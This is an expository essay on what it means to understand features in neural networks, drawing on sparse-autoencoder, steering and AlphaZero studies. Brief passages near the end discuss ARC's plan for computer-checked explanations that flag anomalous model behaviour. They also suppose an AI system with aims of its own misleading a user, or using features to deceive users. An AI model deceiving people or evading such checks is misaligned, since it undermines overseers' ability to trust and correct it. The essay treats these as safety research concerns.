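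This kind of test is better at catching descriptions that are too broad than ones that are too narrow. If "n't" is too broad, the tester will find the error when a text fits the description but the feature doesn't fire. "References to coffee" is too narrow, but a tester could write many texts about espresso and cappuccino, see the feature fire strongly every time, and accept the description. To find the mistake, the tester has to try a text that doesn't fit the description but might still make the feature fire. Han and colleagues' system wrote some texts of this kind, but somebody has to think of the right one. For coffee, other words that share the token would be a sensible place to start.

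Inferring that a feature will be predicted correctly on new inputs because it was on tested ones is an ordinary generalisation, and a varied test with hard cases can support it well. No set of tests will rule out every unexpected result, but the same is true of most scientific claims.

### From a good fit to the right property

A description could predict a feature perfectly on every text and still not name the property the feature responds to. Philosophers call two descriptions coextensive when they are true of exactly the same things. W. V. O. Quine's example was "creature with a heart" and "creature with a kidney". If every creature with one also has the other, a device that detects hearts will always be right about which creatures have kidneys, even though it responds to hearts and not to kidneys.

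The rival descriptions of the apology feature are not coextensive, because researchers can separate them with sentences such as "How do you spell *sorry*?"

Other pairs of descriptions are harder to separate. Suppose a feature in a model that does arithmetic fires on "3 + 5" and "2 + 6" but not on "2 + 5". "The sum is even" and "both numbers are even or both are odd" both fit, and no sum of whole numbers can distinguish them. But the network might add the numbers and check whether the result is even, or it might compare the two numbers without adding them. A researcher could investigate this by changing the activations that carry the sum and seeing whether the feature's value changes. Some philosophers would say that the two descriptions pick out a single property, since one can't be true without the other. Even so, someone who assumed the network adds the numbers first might be wrong about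 how the feature gets its value.

A description can also be accurate without distinguishing a feature from others. In *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, McCann (2026) examined 722 features from two language models, each with a short description by an expert. There were only 235 different descriptions, and 82% of the features shared theirs with at least one other. "Plural nouns" was the description for 101 features. The experts had written in their notes that some of these fired in algebra or scientific writing and others in several languages, but the short description left this out.

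McCann measures how much a description narrows down the choice of feature. If someone picks one of N features at random and reveals only its description, the average uncertainty that remains is

Σ (nₐ/N) log₂ nₐ,

where nₐ is the number of features with description a. It takes log₂ 722, or about 9.5 bits, to identify one of the 722 features. The descriptions supply about 6.65 bits on average, and the remaining 2.85 bits are equivalent to a choice among about seven features. Someone who reads "plural nouns" still has 101 candidates.

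The usual prediction scores can't show whether a description distinguishes a feature from similar ones, because they compare the description only with the firing of its own feature. The description "plural nouns" could score 0.95 on one feature and also score 0.95 on a hundred others. McCann proposes testing a feature against its neighbours, the features that fire on the most similar texts. A judge would receive pairs of texts, one that makes only the target feature fire and one that makes only a neighbour fire. The score would be the share of pairs in which the description leads the judge to favour the target feature's text. A description that fitted both features equally well would score about 0.5. With eight neighbours per feature and four pairs per neighbour, this would take roughly 32 times as many judgements as an ordinary check. McCann left large-scale tests with a language model as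 the judge to later work.

How serious the problem is depends on why two features share a description. A model might detect plural nouns early on and carry the information forward, in which case "plural nouns" could correctly describe features in several layers. McCann's less demanding proposal, which divides a prediction score by the number of features that share the description, would penalise all of them. Descriptions also probably repeat more often in the sample than they do in general, since most of the common ones concern singular and plural. McCann expects automated descriptions to repeat at least as often, but nobody has tested this on the same scale.

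Similar descriptions can hide real differences between features. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* examined five features in a single layer, with descriptions such as "references to cafés and coffee culture". For each feature, the experimenters chose ten words or phrases that fitted its description especially well. After they rescaled the activation values, the matching feature responded most strongly in only two of the five groups. The feature for "drinks, particularly wine and coffee" fired on "cup of poison" but not on the word "coffee" by itself.

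**Random directions with good descriptions.** Even a description that fits a unit well, and fits no other unit, may not describe anything that the network itself represents. To test whether the usual scores would reveal this, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, compared fully trained SAEs with versions in which part of the SAE stayed random. An SAE's encoder determines when each unit fires, and its decoder gives each unit a direction. The three restricted versions differed in what training could change:

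| Version | What stayed random | What training could change |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Frozen decoder | Every unit's direction | The encoder |
| Soft-frozen decoder | Every direction, to within a cosine similarity of 0.8 of its random start | The encoder, and the directions within that limit |
| Frozen encoder | The weights that determine what each unit responds to | The firing thresholds and the directions |

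For each version, GPT-4o-mini described 200 randomly chosen units. A separate copy of the model then used each description to predict which of 100 passages made the unit fire. The fully trained SAE scored 0.90. The soft-frozen version scored 0.88 in the detailed results and 0.87 in the paper's abstract. The soft-frozen version's units included one for time expressions about future events and deadlines.

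A unit that must keep a cosine similarity of 0.8 with its random starting direction can still learn something, though it can't turn all the way to a direction that the network uses. The model's layer has 2,304 dimensions, and two random directions in a space that large are almost always close to a right angle, with a similarity near 0. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance of any unit starting close enough to reach a given direction is negligible. But since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1, a unit could keep a similarity of 0.8 with its start and also have a similarity of 0.6 with a meaningful direction, which would be very high in this space.

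The encoder of the soft-frozen version was also free to learn, so it isn't surprising that the units fired on recognisable kinds of text, and their descriptions may well have been correct. But the prediction check only tests when units fire, so a high score doesn't show that an SAE has found the network's own directions. The score does still measure something, since only about 30% of units scored above 0.7 when the encoder stayed random. Korznikov and colleagues scored interpretability in a single run, so a difference of two or three points is hard to interpret. They present their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not of SAEs themselves.

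*Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) discusses a related experiment in which Heap and colleagues trained SAEs on completely random language models. In several settings, the average scores were similar to those for trained models. Text has a lot of structure, and even an untrained network preserves some of it. So a unit can reliably fire on a recognisable kind of text even though the network has learned nothing about it.

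The claim that a unit fires on apologies can be well supported without establishing that the model represents apologies with that unit. This further claim needs evidence from the model.

### From what triggers a feature to what it does

A description of a feature based on the passages that activate it most strongly covers what makes the feature fire, but not how its firing affects the rest of the network. Similarly, someone can know that smoke sets off a detector without knowing whether the detector rings a bell or turns on the sprinklers.

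In an SAE, what makes a feature fire and how the feature affects the model's output depend on different weights. In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, Liu and Deng (2026) examined both sets of weights without running any texts. They compared each feature's encoder weights with the model's representation of every token in its vocabulary to estimate which tokens would make the feature fire. They then compared its decoder weights with the weights the model uses to choose its next token to estimate which tokens the feature makes more likely.

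In Llama 3.1 8B, many features in the early layers were tied to particular input tokens, but almost none were tied to particular output tokens. In the final layer, more than half were tied to a group of related output tokens. An early feature with an obvious trigger may therefore have no obvious effect on any particular output word. It might instead influence attention, the mechanism by which a model draws on other parts of a text, by changing which parts the next layer draws on.

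Liu and Deng also checked some of the predicted effects. They removed features tied to output tokens and measured how much the model's score changed for the token most closely associated with each feature. In 88% to 100% of pairs, depending on the layer, removing the feature changed the score more than removing a comparison feature of similar strength. This is good evidence for the features they chose, on prompts where those features fired most strongly. But in two Gemma models only about a quarter of the features met their criteria for being tied to output tokens, and the thresholds were partly a matter of judgement.

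Gur-Arieh and colleagues (2025) proposed writing descriptions from a feature's effects on the output. They found that input-based descriptions do not capture these effects, according to *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen, 2026). For the apology feature, an input-based description might be "the words *sorry* and *unfortunately*", and an output-based one might be "softer wording in the rest of the reply". Both could be correct, but a researcher who wants to change the model's tone would need the second.

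Data about when features fire generally can't determine what those features do, no matter how much of it we collect. Suppose a layer contains just two numbers, x and y, and y is 0 on every text anyone has tried. In one network the later layers compute 3x, and in another 3x + 5y. The two networks have the same activations and outputs on all of these texts. But if a researcher raises y by 1, the first network's output stays the same and the second's rises by 5.

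Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, prove a general version of this. If an intervention moves the activations along a direction in which they never vary across the observed texts, those observations are compatible with an initial effect of any size, positive or negative. This holds for a broad class of functions that the later layers might compute. In Guo and colleagues' data, nearly all of a typical steering edit lay in such directions, partly because they compared at most eleven prompts at a time.

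Researchers who have the model can do better, because they can calculate its gradient, the rate at which the output changes as the activations change. When Guo and colleagues removed single features, predictions from the gradient had the right sign in 91% to 97% of cases where the removal had any effect, compared with only 17% to 35% for predictions from the statistical relationship between a feature's activation and the output. In one example, Gemma 2 9B was given the
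 prompt "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Removing the feature ranked first statistically barely changed the probability of "Turkish", while removing the one ranked 23rd raised it from 0.349 to 0.403.

**Steering at more than one strength.** Researchers often check a description by turning the feature up or down and looking at the output. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen argue that one such test covers only a small part of what a feature can do. They studied a feature in Qwen3 1.7B, a small open model, whose top passages contained disclaimers such as "I don't have personal thoughts or emotions". They then asked the model about its identity while adding different amounts of the feature's direction to the activations:

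| Amount added | −1000 | −500 | 0 | +500 | +1000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Replies with a disclaimer | 3.1% | 72.9% | 87.5% | 34.4% | 0% |

If the feature simply produced disclaimers, turning it up should not have made them disappear. At +500 the model often wrote about being deep in contemplation instead. This looks like a second effect of the same feature, but the text had also degraded. Only 12 of 96 replies at that strength were free of heavy repetition, compared with 89 of 96 with nothing added.

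A feature in Gemma 2 2B with a similar description is a cleaner case. When Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen turned it down to −200, disclaimers fell from 97.2% of replies to 61.1%, while replies in which the model spoke as "we" rose from 5.6% to 100%. Nearly 90% of these replies had no heavy repetition. A description based on the top passages did not predict this. But such switches may be rare, since a search through 50 features in Qwen found no other convincing one. The edit was also about a quarter as large as the activations themselves, and an effect that appears only under such a strong edit may have little to do with what the feature does in normal use.

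An intervention can also succeed through a route that the model does not normally use. Take the layer with two numbers again, but suppose that the later layers use only y. In ordinary texts, x is 1 for apologies and 0 otherwise, and y is always 0. A researcher finds a direction that points equally along x and y. The reading along this direction is higher for apologies, so the label "apologies" predicts the reading perfectly.

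She copies the reading from an apology into a text without one. This edit changes both numbers, moving the activation from (0, 0) to (0.5, 0.5), and the change in y changes the output. No ordinary apology has ever affected the output in this way, so the result misleadingly suggests that the model uses this direction to respond to apologies. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe the same problem in work by Makelov and colleagues (2024), whose edit changed a model's answers by activating a normally dormant component.

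Removing a feature can also have no visible effect even though the model was using it, because other features may do the same job. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen found three features in Qwen that they could suppress one at a time, at moderate strength, without damaging the model's recipes or car advice. When they suppressed all three together, some replies kept the form of a recipe but filled it with meaningless codes. A strict search found such codes in 7 of 72 replies, compared with 6 of 2,400 when they instead added random directions of similar size. It found none in 360 replies when they suppressed five other sets of three features.

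*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment on a brain region that mice use to plan movements. When researchers briefly silenced the region on one side of the brain, its activity soon recovered, but when they silenced both sides, it did not recover in the time available. The two sides could evidently restore each other, which the researchers couldn't have established by silencing only one.

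For the apology feature, the most common results would support rather limited conclusions:

| Result | What it supports | What else could explain it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Removing the feature makes refusals blunter | The tone of these replies depended on the feature | The edit disturbed something else |
| Removing it changes nothing | The model could manage without it in these replies | Other features took over |
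| Turning it up produces more uses of "sorry" | Its direction can push the model towards the word | The push was unnaturally strong or used a dormant route |

Some controls rule out particular alternatives. An SAE never reproduces the activations exactly, so replacing them with its output changes more than the chosen feature. Lamsiyah and colleagues recommend adding only the difference that the edit makes,

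h′ = h + D(z′ − z),

where h is the original activation, D is the decoder, and z and z′ are the feature values before and after the edit. Researchers can also compare the result with a random edit of the same size, use values that occur in real texts, and check whether other parts of the model compensate.

Even a well-controlled intervention shows only that the feature makes a difference, which Hu and colleagues distinguish from knowing its role. If refusals become blunter without the apology feature, the feature might have been detecting the bad news, recording that the model has already apologised, or making softer words more likely. These possibilities lead to different predictions. For example, removing the feature should make even the first sentence of a refusal blunter if it makes softer words more likely, but not if it only records an earlier apology. A researcher who tests several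 such predictions can reasonably claim to know what the feature does, at least on the kinds of text she has tried.

### From knowing what a feature does to understanding it

Suppose researchers have done all of this, and someone stores the results in a table. It lists the apology feature's value on every possible text and the model's output after every possible intervention on the feature. A clerk who knows nothing about language models has the table. If someone asks her whether the feature fires on "How do you spell *sorry*?", she finds the right row and reads out the number. If someone asks how a refusal changes when the feature is removed, she reads out the blunter reply. She will pass every prediction check, including those designed to make her fail.

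Most people would hesitate to say that the clerk understands the feature. She couldn't explain why two rows have similar values, or guess a value if a page were missing. Unlike the reciter in the earlier example, who had memorised a correct account of the feature but couldn't apply it, she can answer every question about the feature's behaviour but has no account of it. On Wilkenfeld's view she lacks understanding because her table is no shorter than the facts it records, and on Hills's view because she can't work out one fact from another. Ned Block used a similar case in 1981 to argue that a machine could hold a sensible conversation without being intelligent, if its designers had stored every sensible reply in advance.

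One response is that the table is impossible, so the case has little to do with real researchers. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10⁵⁰ possible texts of ten tokens, and nobody can store or search that many rows. A person who predicts a feature well on many new texts must therefore have found something much shorter than a table, such as a pattern or a rule.

This response seems right, and it explains why passing a prediction check is useful evidence of understanding even though it is not the same as understanding. But a person could memorise a test of 100 passages, so passing it is evidence only if the passages are new to her. And the shorter thing she has found may be only a rule about when the feature fires. Someone who realises that the coffee feature fires on "coff" has a short, accurate rule, but she may not know how the feature affects the model's answers or how it gets its value.

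Someone with an account of the feature also has a practical advantage over the clerk when the model changes. Suppose the developer trains the model further so that it refuses fewer medical questions. Some rows of the table are now wrong, and the clerk can't tell which. Someone who knows that the feature adds a signal for certain words to a signal for unwelcome content would expect it to fire less strongly in replies to medical questions. She might be mistaken, since the training could have changed the feature itself, but she knows which rows to check first. The clerk could keep giving correct answers if she had another table for every possible change to the model, but only because each new answer had been supplied in advance.

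A more moderate response is that understanding comes in degrees, and that the clerk has some. If understanding a subject depends on how well a person's theory fits the facts, how well she can use it and how good her reasons for it are, the clerk does extremely well on the first and badly on the second. On this view the argument should conclude that we understand the feature somewhat better, which is much easier to defend. Someone who has learned that a feature fires on "sorry" knows more about it than someone who has only its number. But appealing to degrees doesn't make the earlier inferences valid, because a person with an excellent description of what triggers a feature may not have even a rough description of its effects.

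The most radical response is that nothing beyond prediction and control is needed. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* comes close to this view by recommending a shift in focus from interpreting internal representations to reliably predicting and controlling what models write. This view has considerable merit. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked. A company that wants its chatbot to refuse requests more gently can look for a feature that has this effect and test the results on thousands of conversations without asking how the feature works. Lamsiyah and colleagues likewise accept that a feature can be useful for control even if researchers have misunderstood its mechanism.

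This is better as advice about what to aim for than as a theory of understanding, because the clerk with her table could predict and control the feature as well as anyone could want without understanding it. It is also most convincing where people can test the results directly. When the important cases are rare or haven't happened yet, people have to extrapolate from those they have tested, and knowing how a feature works is one of the better reasons to trust an extrapolation. Control without that knowledge is also not yet very reliable. In one experiment in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, the unaltered model completed "My favorite sport is" with baseball. Turning up a feature for "mentions of tennis" changed the answer to soccer, and the model began to write about tennis only when the experimenters doubled the strength.

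## Whether an explanation has to be in human terms

People who know how a feature works can make better guesses about cases they haven't tested, but they can know how it works only if someone explains it in terms they can follow. That may be impossible for some features. It may also be unnecessary, since a computer could use an explanation that nobody reads.

### Legible, faithful and useful

An explanation is legible if its reader can follow it, faithful if it is true of how the model works, and useful if it helps someone with a particular task. Good explanations often have all three properties, so it is easy to treat evidence for one as evidence for the others. They come apart in the case of the invented apology feature, which adds a signal for the words "sorry" and "unfortunately" to a signal for unwelcome content. Imagine an engineer who wants a chatbot to refuse requests more gently.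 She might have any of the following:

| What she has | Legible to her | Faithful | Useful for her task |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "The feature compares each reply with a stored list of refusals" | yes | no | no |
| A record of every multiplication behind the feature's value | no | yes | no |
| A second network, trained to choose how far to turn the feature up in each reply | no | it makes no claim about the mechanism | yes |
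| "The feature adds a signal for two words to a signal for unwelcome content" | yes | yes | no |

The account in the last row is correct, but it doesn't help her because it explains only what makes the feature fire, not what the feature does. It would be very useful to a colleague who wanted to know why the feature fires faintly on a question about spelling.

Legibility also depends on the reader. A researcher can follow a sentence about signals from earlier layers, but a customer who complained about a blunt reply probably can't. Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that the best explanation always depends partly on the concepts its readers start with. Those concepts affect the work before anyone writes a description. Researchers who train an SAE assume that features fire rarely and combine linearly, perhaps partly because they expect the resulting units to be easier to understand.

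A preference for readable units need not make an explanation less faithful. An SAE may produce a few broad features or many narrow ones, depending on how researchers set it up. They often treat this as a problem because they assume that the network has one true set of parts. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, question that assumption and would judge a way of dividing up a network by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention. If one SAE has a single feature for apologies and another has separate features for apologies about late replies and apologies about refused requests, both may be accurate at different levels of detail. A researcher can then choose whichever is easier to think with, as long as it doesn't lead her to expect the wrong results from an intervention.

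People do seem to need a legible explanation in order to understand. De Regt, Dieks and Hills all expect a person to draw conclusions from an explanation, which she can't do if she can't follow it. An expert might be able to translate the record of every multiplication for the engineer, but if no faithful translation is possible, the record won't help her understand the feature, however accurate it is.

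### The conjecture that people can understand networks

Ayonrinde and Jaburi think that mechanistic interpretability depends on a conjecture they call the Principle of Explanatory Optimism, which is roughly that people can understand the algorithms of networks that generalise. In the strong version, people can understand everything important for the network's behaviour, and in the weak version, most of it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi allow people plenty of time, concise explanations, memory devices and other tools to reach this understanding.

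A neural network may use concepts that people don't have. These aren't necessarily a problem, since people can learn new concepts. The worrying ones are those that people couldn't grasp however well someone explained them, which Ayonrinde and Jaburi call alien concepts. Explanatory Optimism implies that few or none of these are vital to how a network behaves.

Mechanistic interpretability needs something like Explanatory Optimism because it aims to explain networks to people. If networks relied mostly on alien concepts, researchers could trace every connection in a circuit and still not know what it was computing. Ayonrinde and Jaburi conclude that a convincing argument against even the weak version should make researchers reconsider what they work on. Their larger worry is that machines may make discoveries in mathematics and science before people do. People can learn these discoveries from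 the machines if Explanatory Optimism is true, but otherwise they may have to live in a world built on knowledge that no human has.

None of this is evidence that the conjecture is true, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi leave arguments for its truth to future work. They do offer an analogy with universal computers, any of which can simulate any other given enough time and memory. Perhaps some intelligences can likewise explain any other of the same class. But simulating something is much easier than understanding it. Someone with enough time and paper could do every multiplication in a language model by hand, but she would still not know why the apology feature fired.

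The conjecture is also rather vague. It covers systems within some "explanatory complexity class", which Ayonrinde and Jaburi leave for others to define. If the class turned out to contain exactly the systems people can explain, the conjecture would be trivially true. Ayonrinde and Jaburi do suggest that an explanation should be relatively short, its length growing more slowly than the number of parameters P (the weights and other numbers set during training). This rules out very little, because a length of P^0.9 words meets the requirement but comes to a billion words for a model with 10 billion parameters, or about 10,000 novels.

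The conjecture could also fail in ways that matter less than Ayonrinde and Jaburi's discussion suggests. If people could understand the features a model uses to deceive users but not the ones it uses to play chess, safety researchers would lose little. How much a failure matters for a given purpose depends on which concepts are alien, and a statement about "most" of a network's behaviour doesn't identify them.

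### Whether a trained network can be made short enough

Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, give a reason to be pessimistic. A programmer needs fewer than 100 lines of code to define a network that learns to recognise objects, and students can understand those lines. But the trained network has millions of weights, and researchers can inspect every one of them and still not be able to explain how it tells a cat from a dog.

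Lillicrap and Kording think that, so far at least, people have needed a compact description of a system to understand it meaningfully. They compare tic-tac-toe, which has 255,168 possible games but can be played without ever losing by following three rules, with Go. No such short set of rules is known for Go. If a game lasts 800 moves with 100 options at each, there are 100⁸⁰⁰ = 10¹⁶⁰⁰ possible games, and knowledge that rules out half of them still leaves about 10¹⁵⁹⁹·⁷. Any short list of rules for playing Go will omit many others that would improve a player's results.

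Lillicrap and Kording expect networks with broader abilities to be even harder to compress, because these networks store facts about the world that nobody could derive from a general principle. People know, for example, that balloons are made of rubber or foil, that children and clowns often hold them, and that a famous song has red ones. Lillicrap and Kording cite estimates that people can recognise about 30,000 kinds of object and know more than a megabyte of information about their own language. Engineers have found it hard to shrink networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, to fewer than about 100,000 parameters, and people can't interpret even the shrunken versions.

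Lillicrap and Kording therefore recommend trying to understand how a network learns. Researchers can state its architecture, learning rule and the error it minimises in a few equations, and they can change these to build systems for other tasks. On this view, the training code is the better thing to try to understand, at least for now.

The training code isn't much help to someone who wants to understand one feature. The same code produced the apology feature, the coffee feature and every other feature in the model, so it can't explain how they differ. She could add the training data, since the code and the data together largely determine the weights, but her explanation would then be enormous, and she would have to repeat the training to learn anything from it. Lillicrap and Kording could reasonably reply that they want to know why networks develop such features at all, and that the code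 is a sensible place to look.

Their argument also concerns whole networks, and a short description may be enough for a part of one. Nobody can compress an encyclopaedia into a page, but most people can understand a single article in it. If an SAE had a million features, each with a ten-word description, someone reading 250 words a minute could get through all 10 million words in about 670 hours, or four months of full-time work. She couldn't remember every description, but she could look up the ones she needed.

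A list of features doesn't show how they interact. A million features form about 500 billion pairs, and the list doesn't show which pairs matter. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, draw a similar lesson from biology. Scientists have mapped all the nerve connections of a small worm, *C. elegans*, but this hasn't been enough to understand how its nervous system works.

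For Lillicrap and Kording, progress would mean having an intermediate language in which researchers could write code that builds a capable network directly, without training it. The Python program that sets the weights of curve detectors is a small example, although it covers only one family of neurons in one image network. Lillicrap and Kording are more doubtful about analogies with physics, where temperature and pressure describe a gas without mentioning individual atoms. The atoms in a gas are interchangeable and quickly lose any trace of their past, whereas each cell in a brain may be unique and carry traces of the animal's whole life. The units in a trained network seem roughly like brain cells in this respect.

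They accept that a simplified description can predict something as limited as eye movements, but not that one could do what a brain does. They are probably right, but an explanation rarely has to replace the thing it explains. Someone can use an idealised label such as "apologies" to explain why a feature fired on a refusal, even though the label isn't enough to produce the refusal.

Some evidence also suggests that trained networks are more readable than one might expect. AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, learned chess by playing against itself, without seeing any human games. According to *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022), researchers could still accurately estimate many human chess concepts from its activations. They also found several patterns that people could interpret by using a second method that did not look for particular concepts. These results don't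 establish that human concepts account for most of AlphaZero's play, and researchers who look for human concepts won't discover concepts that humans lack.

Lillicrap and Kording seem right that nobody will ever hold a large network in mind all at once. That still leaves a lot of room for people to understand particular features, and they allow that even a network trained on ImageNet may be understandable. They also say that superhuman AI systems might come to understand such a network even if people never do.

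### Features for which people have no word

In 2016, the program AlphaGo surprised Go experts with its 37th move in the second game of its match against Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that AlphaGo may have recognised a general pattern that people had no concept or word for. They assume that human and machine concepts nearly always differ somewhat, even when they look the same, and argue that researchers should therefore invent new words.

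One of their examples is a "sentiment neuron" that OpenAI found in 2017, whose activation correlated fairly well with whether a sentence was positive or negative. The name suggests that the neuron tracks what people mean by sentiment, so Hewitt and colleagues would rather call its concept *sentiment_M*, with M for machine. By the same reasoning, "apologies" would become *apology_M*, and anyone who read that label would be less surprised that some apologies don't make the feature fire.

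A good new word, such as "doomscroll", has to be general enough to use often and specific enough to tell the listener something. A word for the exact arrangement of chairs around someone's table would be too specific, because people would hardly ever use it. Hewitt and colleagues think that needing words to meet both requirements would steer researchers away from explanations that are too detailed, such as a complete circuit diagram, and from ones that are too general.

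Hewitt and colleagues concede that people may be able to describe anything with the words they already have, but say that the descriptions would be long and awkward. Without the word "house", people would have to describe a house every time they mentioned one, and they couldn't form "houseboat" or "courthouse". This is a good reason to want new words, but it supports a weaker claim than the one in the paper's title. If a long description is possible, people can understand the concept with their existing vocabulary, even if doing so is inconvenient.

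In a sense every feature already has a new name, namely its number in a database. The numbers avoid the confusion that arose when experts gave 101 different features the description "plural nouns", but nobody can do much with "feature 48,213" in a sentence. Hewitt and colleagues tried to create words that people could use in sentences when they write to a model. They add a word w to the model's vocabulary and put it in a set of prompts. For each prompt x they have a preferred response y_c and a rejected response y_r. They then adjust E_w, the list of numbers that represents the new word, to minimise the average of

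L(x, y_c, y_r),

where L is lower when the model favours the preferred response. The rest of the model stays fixed, so it behaves exactly as before whenever nobody uses the word. They tested the method on Gemma, an open model from Google, with three words:

- **A word for length.** They replaced "ensure" in instructions such as "Ensure that the response is between 400–600 words". With the ordinary word, none of Gemma's responses in the test met the length requirement. With the new word, many more did.
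- **A word for diversity.** They asked Gemma to guess a number from 1 to 9. It nearly always said 5 or 7, so even after 100 guesses it had only about a 20% chance of having named a randomly chosen number. Uniformly random guesses would reach 69% after just ten. The new word made Gemma's guesses much more varied.
- **A word for what Gemma considers good.** Gemma scored several of its own responses to each instruction, and the researchers trained the word on the best and worst of them. When they asked for responses that were "extremely" good in this sense, Gemma gave them an average score of 3.8 out of 5. When they asked for "extremely not" good ones, the average was 3.2.

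The researchers never trained the new word in a negated sentence. But when they asked for a tiramisu recipe that was extremely *not* good in this sense, Gemma refused, and refusals were often among the responses it scored lowest. So the new word combined sensibly with ordinary English.

These words evidently work as controls, but it is less clear what people learned from them. People already had the concepts of length and diversity. With the third word, the researchers learned something about Gemma's preferences by reading its responses, and reported in ordinary English that the recipe was effusive and used rich language. The new word was useful because it let them request more examples. The method also fits a word to pairs of responses, so the word needn't correspond to any single feature inside the model. Hewitt and colleagues accept that new words don't solve the problem of faithfulness,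 and judge a word by whether people can communicate something useful with it.

### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, tested whether people could learn a machine's concepts without words for them. They searched AlphaZero's activations for directions that might represent chess concepts, without choosing the concepts in advance. They kept only concepts that appeared new to human chess and that a weaker version of AlphaZero could learn from examples. They represented each concept by a set of chess positions with AlphaZero's solutions.

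Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, first tried to solve some positions, then studied AlphaZero's solutions to examples of each concept, and finally tried new positions that illustrated the same concepts. All four did better after studying the solutions. Schut and colleagues describe the study as a small, preliminary proof of concept.

The grandmasters may have improved simply because they got used to AlphaZero's style and became more willing to choose moves they would normally reject. With only four participants, it is hard to tell this apart from learning a specific concept. A study could test this by showing players the solutions for one concept and testing them on another. If they improved just as much, they probably hadn't learned the concept itself.

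If they did learn it, at least some understanding doesn't require words. The grandmasters had to find the right moves in positions they hadn't seen, so memorising solutions wouldn't have been enough. De Regt and Dieks would probably count this as evidence of understanding, although Hills would also want the grandmasters to explain why the moves were good.

The study also gives limited support to Explanatory Optimism. It suggests that some concepts outside C_H are learnable, but it can't show how many, because the researchers had already discarded those that the weaker network couldn't learn. The choice of participants also matters. Hewitt and colleagues borrow the psychologist Lev Vygotsky's idea that people learn best when something is just beyond what they can do unaided, but a concept just beyond a world champion may be far beyond everyone else.

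### Explanations for a computer to use

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that works on the theory of AI safety, wants to find *heuristic explanations* of what networks do, which a computer could use to check a model even if nobody could understand them.

The idea builds on *Formalizing the Presumption of Independence* (2022) by Christiano, Neyman and Xu of ARC. A heuristic argument estimates a quantity by assuming that things are unrelated until someone points out a relationship. For the apology feature, let W be 1 if a text triggers the word signal and 0 otherwise, and let U be 1 if it triggers the unwelcome-content signal. The feature fires strongly when both are 1, and the average of WU is the share of texts on which this happens:

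E[WU] = E[W]·E[U] + Cov(W, U).

If W is 1 in 1% of texts and U is 1 in 2%, the default estimate is that both are 1 in 0.01 × 0.02, or 0.02%, of texts. If the real figure is 0.8%, forty times as high, an explanation has to trace the difference, the covariance of 0.0078, to something in the network, such as earlier weights that make the model write "unfortunately" when the news is bad. The resulting estimate has no guarantee, unlike a compact proof, and a later argument could revise it.

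ARC hopes to use such explanations to detect unusual behaviour. A computer would have an explanation of why a model behaves well on a trusted set of inputs. When the model gave an ordinary-looking answer to a new input, the computer would check whether the same explanation covered that answer. For example, it would flag a text that made the apology feature fire strongly but triggered neither of the usual signals. The explanation could be a billion numbers long, since nobody would have to read it.

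An explanation written for a computer would partly avoid the compressibility objection, because a computer can handle an explanation that is far too long for a person. The explanation must still be shorter than a list of every case, or it won't cover new inputs. Large networks may not have such explanations, and if they do, a computer may not be able to find them in a reasonable time.

If it all worked, people wouldn't have to understand the apology feature, but they would still have to choose the trusted inputs and know why the checking method deserves their confidence. They would also have to decide what to do about a flagged text, and an explanation they could understand would help them a lot with that.

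### Reaching the goal without an explanation

Maya Krishnan goes further in *Against Interpretability* (2020). She argues that "interpretability" has no precise meaning when applied to algorithms, and that people usually want it for another purpose, such as justifying a decision or preventing discrimination. Because there may be other ways to achieve those purposes, she thinks people who insist on interpretability have mistaken one possible solution for the problem.

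The argument works well for many practical questions. If a company worries that its chatbot is blunter with people who write in a regional dialect, it can send the same requests in several dialects and compare the replies. It doesn't need to know what the apology feature does. If the replies differ, it can retrain the chatbot and repeat the test.

Such tests are less reassuring when the cases where errors matter most are rare or unlike anything people have tried. Nguyen (2026) similarly observes in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* that most predictive regularities in deep learning hold only in closely related settings, whereas the gravity that acts on the Earth's surface also keeps the Moon in orbit.

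Krishnan claims only that people can often do without interpretability, and that seems correct. Her argument has less force for a scientist who wants to know how a network works for its own sake. It is still useful to ask anyone who wants an explanation of a feature what they would do with it.

### When an AI system does the understanding

AI systems already write most descriptions of features, and some can describe their own activations. A future system might study a feature more thoroughly than any person has time to. If it traced the apology feature through every layer and told the engineer that the feature was safe to remove, she might have good reason to believe this, but she wouldn't understand why it was true.

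Ayonrinde and Jaburi compare predictions without explanations to zero-knowledge proofs, which are used in cryptography and can convince someone that a statement is true without revealing anything about why. In another example, an AI system recommends a stock. If its past tips were good, the user has a reason to believe it, but that reason has nothing to do with the company. They add that a system with aims of its own might be trying to mislead her.

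Track records are also less informative for AI systems than for people. Nguyen notes that human expertise tends to build up smoothly, whereas AI systems have solved research-level mathematics problems and also answered that 9.11 is greater than 9.9. A system that was right about a thousand features could be wrong about the next one in a way no human expert would.

The engineer is in a better position if the system also tells her that the feature adds two signals and makes softer wording more likely. She has still learned this from testimony, but students learn most things that way, and some of them come to understand their subject. She has begun to understand the feature if she can draw new conclusions from the account, but if she can only repeat it, she is in the same position as the reciter.

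An explanation with some content also lets her check the system's work, because it gives her much more to test than a bare verdict of "safe". For example, she can predict what removing the unwelcome-content signal will do, then run the experiment to see whether the prediction holds.

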